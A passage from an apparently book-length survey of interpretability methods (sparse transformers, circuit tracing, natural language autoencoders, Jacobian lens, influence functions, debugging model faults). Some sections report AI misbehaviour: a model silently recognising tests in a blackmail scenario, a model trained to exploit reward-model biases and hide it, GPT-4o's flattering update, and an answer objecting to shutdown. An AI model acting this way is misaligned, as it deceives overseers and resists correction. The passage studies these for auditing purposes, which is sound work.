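Making the pneumonia model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Caruana's team measured the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. This was 0.858 for the additive model with pairs and 0.846 for a random forest. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, gives each input a fixed weight and did almost as well, at 0.843.

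In a broader 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An engineer with a table of meaningful quantities should therefore try a readable model first and give it up only if the evidence justifies doing so.

Some readable designs perform less well. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the usual weights with curves that people can plot, but Gao and colleagues report that these networks often train less reliably than ordinary ones and do worse as models or inputs grow.

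The result for tables does not carry over to images and language, where individual inputs mean little. A doctor can learn something from a curve for age but not from one for the brightness of the 5,000th pixel. A readable model of language must first turn words into meaningful quantities, and a large network usually does that step.

### Language models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

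The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the model used it.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. At the opening mark, an early layer produces one signal that shows a quotation mark is present and a second that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

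The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure they had not seen before. The model determines how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 200 symbols they give only 0.01. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

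Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule if it applied to no more than half the text and if restoring the weight only where the rule applied reliably recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text.

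Rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short rule that passed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both for training and for use. Keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and the team does not expect this method to produce a leading model. Explaining each of the three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

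The team has begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

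### Language models with a readable last step

An easier approach makes only part of the model readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates the values of concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then computes the output from those values. The model can lose accuracy if the concepts omit something important, so later designs add a channel for information the concepts don't cover. This channel restores accuracy but makes the explanation less complete.

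Guide Labs, a startup, applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 randomisation tests. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), Adebayo argues that reverse engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer.

To build Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its activations into contributions from these concepts, from other concepts it learns without labels, and from a remainder. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of these contributions. An engineer can discourage a topic without retraining the model by subtracting the topic's contribution from the token scores it raises.

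The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot separate the performance lost to readability from the effect of less training. In more controlled experiments, the team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer had a small effect on how performance improved with computing power, and the performance loss did not grow with scale. That loss is far smaller than the one in OpenAI's sparse models, though the evidence comes from the company that developed the method.

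The explanations also cover much less. The company's measure of how much of a prediction runs through concepts includes the unlabelled ones, so the value can be high even when people cannot name everything that mattered. A label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. An engineer who removed that concept would change more than the label suggests.

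They do not claim the whole model is understandable. An engineer can see that "sports" raised the score of a word, but an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters determined that "sports" applied to this sentence. Explaining why requires tracing the computation inside the transformer.

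## Tracing and translating a model's internal computation

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing the computation inside ordinary transformers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between the input and one particular output, whereas feature attribution gives each input a score.

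### A readable substitute for the neurons

Circuit tracing keeps a transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and replaces its neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activations it receives. The transcoder instead predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, so it can take over that step of the computation.

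Each feature in the transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted outputs of that neuron layer and every later one:

*a*ₖ = *J*(*E*ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₘ = *D*₁ₘ *a*₁ + *D*₂ₘ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₘₘ *a*ₘ

Here *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, *a*ₖ lists the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ*ₘ is the predicted output of neuron layer *m*. *E* and *D* are tables of weights. The function *J* keeps numbers above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

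The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron layers in a small research model with a transcoder. On test passages that left out the easiest predictions, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

The researchers therefore build a corrected substitute for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add those errors back as fixed "error nodes". They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position receives from the others. On that prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way, because the error nodes would make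 up the difference even if the transcoder were poor.

### From features to a graph

With the attention patterns fixed, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a single weight. For example, if "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature, it contributes 1. If "ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2. If an error node contributes −0.3, the total is 1.9. With a threshold of 1.5, the later feature is active. Without "ends in 6", the total would be 0.9 and the later feature would be inactive.

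An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. A program first rescales the contributions, ignoring their signs, so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, then

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

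gives the influence of every node on every other node along paths of any length. For example, if a node supplies 40% of the input to a second node, which supplies half the input to a third, that path has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers group those with similar roles by hand and name the groups.

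The graph describes the substitute, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They suppress a group of features, usually by reversing the sign of the features' activations, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

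Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic, because the researchers hold the outputs of the neuron layers fixed across the range where they intervene. This guarantees that some effects on other features match the graph. In many tests, they also choose the range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

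### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues plotted how strongly every feature responded to each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For "36+59=", the graph had two main routes.

One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates features for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

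The table entries are necessary because a feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, its value *f*(*x*, *y*) is one amount that depends on *x* plus another that depends on *y*. It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both pairs on the left, but then it would also be active for at least one pair on the right, and those pairs add up to 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

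The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate almost unchanged, and the model answered 98. Its last digit matches that of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the 6 had replaced the 9, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact wrong answers.

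Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the original answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described the method taught in school, not the one in the graph. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. An engineer who asks a model how it reached an answer may therefore get a description of how a person would reach it.

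The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts, such as in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Altering the feature to fix addition errors could therefore cause errors in citations.

Parts of this method resemble the networks for modular addition, since the last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10. Ameisen and colleagues discuss a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly by their size and partly by remainders, consistent with the clock method. The two accounts largely agree, but waves do not describe some features in the graph, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

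### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those show only a small part of what the model computes.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves some of the most interesting steps out of the graph. The model correctly answered "B" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer to a feature on the text after "(B)" that marks a correct answer. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that information influenced the answer by changing which option the attention layers drew on.

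Error nodes can also hide the crucial step. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training.

The graphs normally show only active features, but a suppressed feature can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. When the model invents an answer about a familiar person, it may do so because those features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

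Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. In the small research model, the estimated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the estimates and measurements were in the same order. When they intervened on both the substitute model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a step between nearby layers than for a long chain of steps.

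Reading a graph takes a trained researcher one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. In a summary of the work, Anthropic noted that the prompts were only tens of words long, whereas modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

### A repeat on a known circuit

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Goodfire wrote its own version of the method and tried it on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Goodfire could compare its graph with the findings of Michael Hanna and colleagues, who in 2023 had identified neurons that favour later years over earlier ones.

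Its transcoder had about 590,000 features and matched the model's next token 59% of the time. The graph led to features that favour larger numbers, as expected. But the most influential feature hardly adjusted to the starting year, unlike the neurons that Hanna's team had found. It favoured 62 as the end of the war even when the start was 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, which suggests that the transcoder had split one general comparison into many narrow features.

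This supports the claim that the method can find relevant parts of a computation with little guidance. It also shows that the transcoder may divide the computation differently from the model's neurons. For most behaviours of a large model, no earlier analysis exists that would reveal such a difference.

### Training a model to describe activations

Attribution graphs and autoencoders produce complex results, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. The method it introduces produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation (the list of numbers at a single token and layer) and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second,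 the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, both models learn to reduce

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by the usual small adjustments to its parameters. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely. This lets training work even though nobody knows the correct description.

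The team reports the share of variance in the activations that the descriptions recover. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 1, and the average squared error in rebuilding them is 0.3, the share is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which meaningless words stand for numbers. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. Some early runs without the summaries ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its paragraphs or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, though these changes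 would probably have destroyed a private code.

The team also tested whether descriptions included facts that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Results improved during training on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that just read the conversation would probably do well on the same tests, so the results show that training makes descriptions more informative, but not that the method is better than ones that need less computation.

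Activation oracles, which Anthropic listed among its research in December 2025, instead answer a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" They learn from examples with known answers. An engineer can ask exactly what they want to know, but the question also gives the oracle a hint it can use to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions changed the scores of their own oracles by up to 10%. When asked about a request for help bypassing an electronic lock, one of these oracles gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

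### Signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The autoencoders gave investigators leads on several faults, including unexpected replies in Russian, and suggested that the model often represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which would make the test result misleading.

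One scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the published example, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

No one can directly verify what a model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one, and used another model to decide whether any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this model on 97% of them.

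The method flagged 4% of ordinary programming sessions, and the flagged sessions were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, no response mentioned that the model was being tested.

The team then obtained a direction in the model's activations by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that did not. Adding this direction to the activations raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure. The team also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

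These results are good evidence that the descriptions reflect some internal signal of being tested, but they do not show how often the model recognises a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, a sample of 50 from each response would mark about 5% of responses as aware even if the model never recognised a test, and a larger sample would mark more. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than simply reading the text did, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate an absolute rate.

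### An audit with a known answer

A model with a planted fault makes a stricter test because investigators can check whether their result is right. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

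Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of the odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that connected this with known biases of reward models. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that linked them. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably raise the success rate.

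The autoencoder's advantage depended on the conditions. Agents that could search the original training documents often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents discovered. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no descriptions that mentioned reward models, so an investigator who picked that layer could have missed the cause.

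The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already held some knowledge of the study. Its descriptions might partly reflect that knowledge as well as the activation it received. An auditor may not mind, since the altered model did contain the knowledge, but the result would then be weaker evidence about what the model was computing when it added the chocolate.

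### Why a fluent description can be false

For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors are common, and they did not become rarer with training. The description only has to lead the reconstructor to roughly the right numbers, and naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty may do this almost as well as naming the correct one. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to which sentence.

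They found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and they use several checks before they rely on a description.

| Check | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the description with the text the model received | Invented names, quotations and events | Says nothing about claims that concern the model's reasoning |
| Look for the same claim at neighbouring tokens | Claims that recur are more often true | A mistake can recur too |
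| Delete a claim and rebuild the activation | Deleting true claims does more damage on average | Too noisy to settle a single case |
| Edit the description and change the model's activation to match | Whether the described content affects the output | Often fails even when the description seems right |
| Compare with autoencoder features, attribution graphs or training data | Independent support | These sources have gaps of their own |

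The fourth check tests cause and effect. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited version into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model wrote a line that ended with the new rhyme, though some of those lines were odd.

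That edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might only have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the version of the model that Anthropic sells to developers.

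The descriptions take time to produce as well as to check. Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine and may choose the wrong ones.

### The Jacobian lens

Another method, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes less compute and translates an activation into a list of words. It builds on an older technique called the logit lens. The last step in a language model turns the final layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activation, skipping the layers in between. This can give poor results, because those layers may change how the model represents a concept.

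The Jacobian lens takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens uses the average effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it then mentions them.

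Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a large first number at the final layer makes "Texas" a likely output. If a middle layer holds (0, 2), the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. But if the later layers on average turn each unit of the second number into 0.8 units of the first, the Jacobian lens gives "Texas" a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic used the lens to argue that language models have something like a "global workspace". In theories of the brain, this is a small set of contents that a person can report and deliberately reason with, while most processing stays out of reach. According to MindBlog, the concepts that the lens identifies had all five properties the team was looking for. The narrower, practical claim for engineers is that the lens may show intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning but leaves out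 of its answer.

An average can hide an effect if a few contexts behave very differently. If the rate in the example is 0.8 in nine contexts and −6 in a tenth, the average is only 0.12. In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. Dropping the tenth context in the example would raise the average to 0.8. The new lens also passes effects back through the layers differently and filters out irrelevant words. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

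The GitHub project *JLence* rebuilt the lens from its description for four small open-weight models and compared its Jacobians with the effect of small changes to the activations. The two agreed to within 1–2%. This confirms the arithmetic, but the interpretation of the resulting words still needs separate tests. Both versions of the lens apply one fixed table per layer to every input, so they cannot account for effects that vary with context. They also do not explain how the model arrived at a concept.

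### Narrower aims at two laboratories

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to reverse engineer whole models, but both teams have since focused more on practical uses. DeepMind's team, which had already given autoencoders a lower priority, announced this change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a safety problem and measures progress on tasks with a testable result. The paper's leading example is work at Anthropic that changed the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to treat an evaluation as a test. Researchers can find a direction for such a change by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts, without understanding how the whole model works.

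In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to work with a measurable effect on today's models. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead". Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

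Anthropic's team moved in the same direction. Its research page describes early work on mapping mechanisms and a growing emphasis on applying the methods to real models. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that the mechanisms involved in even simple prompts are so complex that a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the newer applied work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check in future pre-release audits whether models are aware of being tested without saying so, though they still advise scepticism about individual claims in the descriptions.

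There are still good arguments for the complete programme. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected results within ten years. This is a reason to fund some research without a clear application, but it doesn't show that reverse engineering networks is the right choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from both laboratories, lists many problems that such research could address.

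*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new standard of success because requiring a tool to beat simpler methods on a chosen task will favor tools that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since they can invent the reasoning that an investigator wants to monitor. That risk is real, but the hidden-aim audit counts against the claim that the autoencoders fail as practical tools, because agents used them to find a cause that they could not reliably find with earlier tools.

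In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave another reason to study mechanisms without a fixed target. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on this approach.

The choice between these aims depends partly on what engineers want to claim. A monitor is useful if it catches some serious faults that other methods miss. But an auditor who wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal needs to know that the tools would probably have found one. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding nothing with their graphs would be only modest evidence of safety, because the graphs could easily have missed the relevant computation.

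## Finding and repairing faults in a trained model

Engineers often start with a fault that somebody has already noticed. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a version of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle using a camera, by driving two miles of a four-lane highway while a computer recorded the images and his steering. The network then drove by itself for about four miles. When the vehicle reached a bridge, it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

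Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, explains what had gone wrong. The network's weights, about 4,000 in total, connected a small camera image to four hidden neurons, and those neurons to a row of possible steering directions. He drew the weights into each hidden neuron as a picture, with white squares for positive weights and black for negative ones. The weights from the upper corners were large, and the network made little use of the centre and bottom.

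During training, the upper left corner of the image always showed grass. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the patch of grass looked, so its size was a good indicator of how far to turn right. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. Guardrails caused the same problem. On 32 test images with a guardrail, the average steering error was more than twice the average for the whole test set.

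Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* gives a slightly different account, in which Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network's responses to many images. The thesis includes such tests but explains this fault mainly through pictures of the network's weights.

Pomerleau tried adding random noise to every pixel during training, a common way to stop a network from relying on accidental details, but this made the network worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then tried noise that looked like passing cars and guardrails. Three times out of four, the training program recoloured a patch of the image or added a new one, usually near an upper corner. The retrained network relied mainly on the line at the left of the lane, and it handled guardrail images about as well as the others. Its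 best run was 21.2 miles and ended when the width of the road changed.

More driving might not have fixed the fault. Pomerleau points out that bridges are rare, so a network could reduce its total error by relying on grass, even if it made a few large mistakes on bridges.

Programmers debug ordinary software in much the same way. They reproduce the fault, locate its cause, explain how the cause produces the fault, repair it and check that nothing else has broken. Pomerleau could do all this because his network was tiny and its weights formed pictures of a road. Each step is harder with a modern language model.

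### Reproducing the fault

Engineers who have a model's parameters and the exact input can usually repeat its calculation. But chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question may trigger a fault only once in 100 attempts. At that rate, an engineer would have to ask it roughly 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

The input that triggered a fault may also be hard to get. In August and September 2025, users complained that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the fault.

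Similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, followed in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, including a bug in the code that manages conversations. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning only once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

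### A fault in the code and a fault without a location

The 2025 complaints about Claude also came from errors outside the model's parameters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time:

- A routing error connected with the length of the input affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.
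- A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the models generated text.
- A compiler mishandled the step that finds the highest-scoring next tokens. This affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. But each bug had a specific location, and engineers could fix it without changing what the models had learned. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had found the root causes and taken measures against each.

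In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

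Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have 0.3 times the weight of the main signal, the honest answer scores higher, 0.92 to 0.77. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. The training code may be correct in both cases, and neither signal is unreasonable by itself.

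OpenAI had a list of differences from the previous version and a plausible account of how they had combined to cause the fault, but no faulty line of code. To confirm the account, engineers could retrain the model with different combinations of the changes. Even four changes give 16 combinations, each needing its own training run.

One of the Claude Code faults falls between these cases. Anthropic had added an instruction to keep the model's final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and repeated the tests, so they could identify the line that caused the problem, as with ordinary code. But this did not explain what in the model made it worse at programming when its answers had a length limit.

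### Tracing an answer to its training data

When a fault comes from the training data, engineers want to know which examples to correct. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical for a model that learned from billions of passages. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They are a method from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted for modern machine learning in 2017.

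If *z* is a training example and *t* is a test case, removing *z* changes the loss on *t* by approximately

(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. ∇*L*(*z*) lists the slope of the loss on *z* for each parameter, and ∇*L*(*t*) lists the slopes of the loss on *t*. *H*, the Hessian, is the table of how quickly each slope of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes. The product of 1/*n* and the last two terms estimates how far the parameters would move if the model were trained without *z*, and multiplying by ∇*L*(*t*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on *t*.

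Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and always predicts *w*. Trained with squared error on the values 1, 2 and 9, it learns their mean, 4. The slope of the loss on 9 is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, and *H* is 2, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change *w* by ⅓ × (−10/2) = −1.67. The true change is −2.5, since the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. With 100 examples that average 4, the predicted change from removing a 9 is −0.05, and the true change is −0.0505. The estimate is good when each example has only a small effect.

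The main difficulty is the size of *H*. For a model with a billion parameters, the table has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, approximated it with much smaller tables and applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a small model generated an answer objecting to being shut down by its operators, the most influential passages tended to share words with the answer. For the largest model, they tended to share the answer's theme, such as a machine that wants to survive.

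Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a model's answer was usually spread over many training passages. An engineer investigating a flattering answer may therefore find thousands of examples that each contributed a little, with no single one to correct. They could search only part of the training data, because the method needs a gradient for every passage it considers.

In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often poor for deep networks and depended on details such as the network's depth. People usually want to know what a model would have become if it had never seen an example. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the formula comes closer to predicting what would happen if training continued from the current parameters with less weight on that example and a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. The estimates can still help engineers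 find mislabelled data, but they are weaker evidence about how the model would have turned out without the example, particularly since different random starting values can make different examples influential.

### A feature behind emergent misalignment

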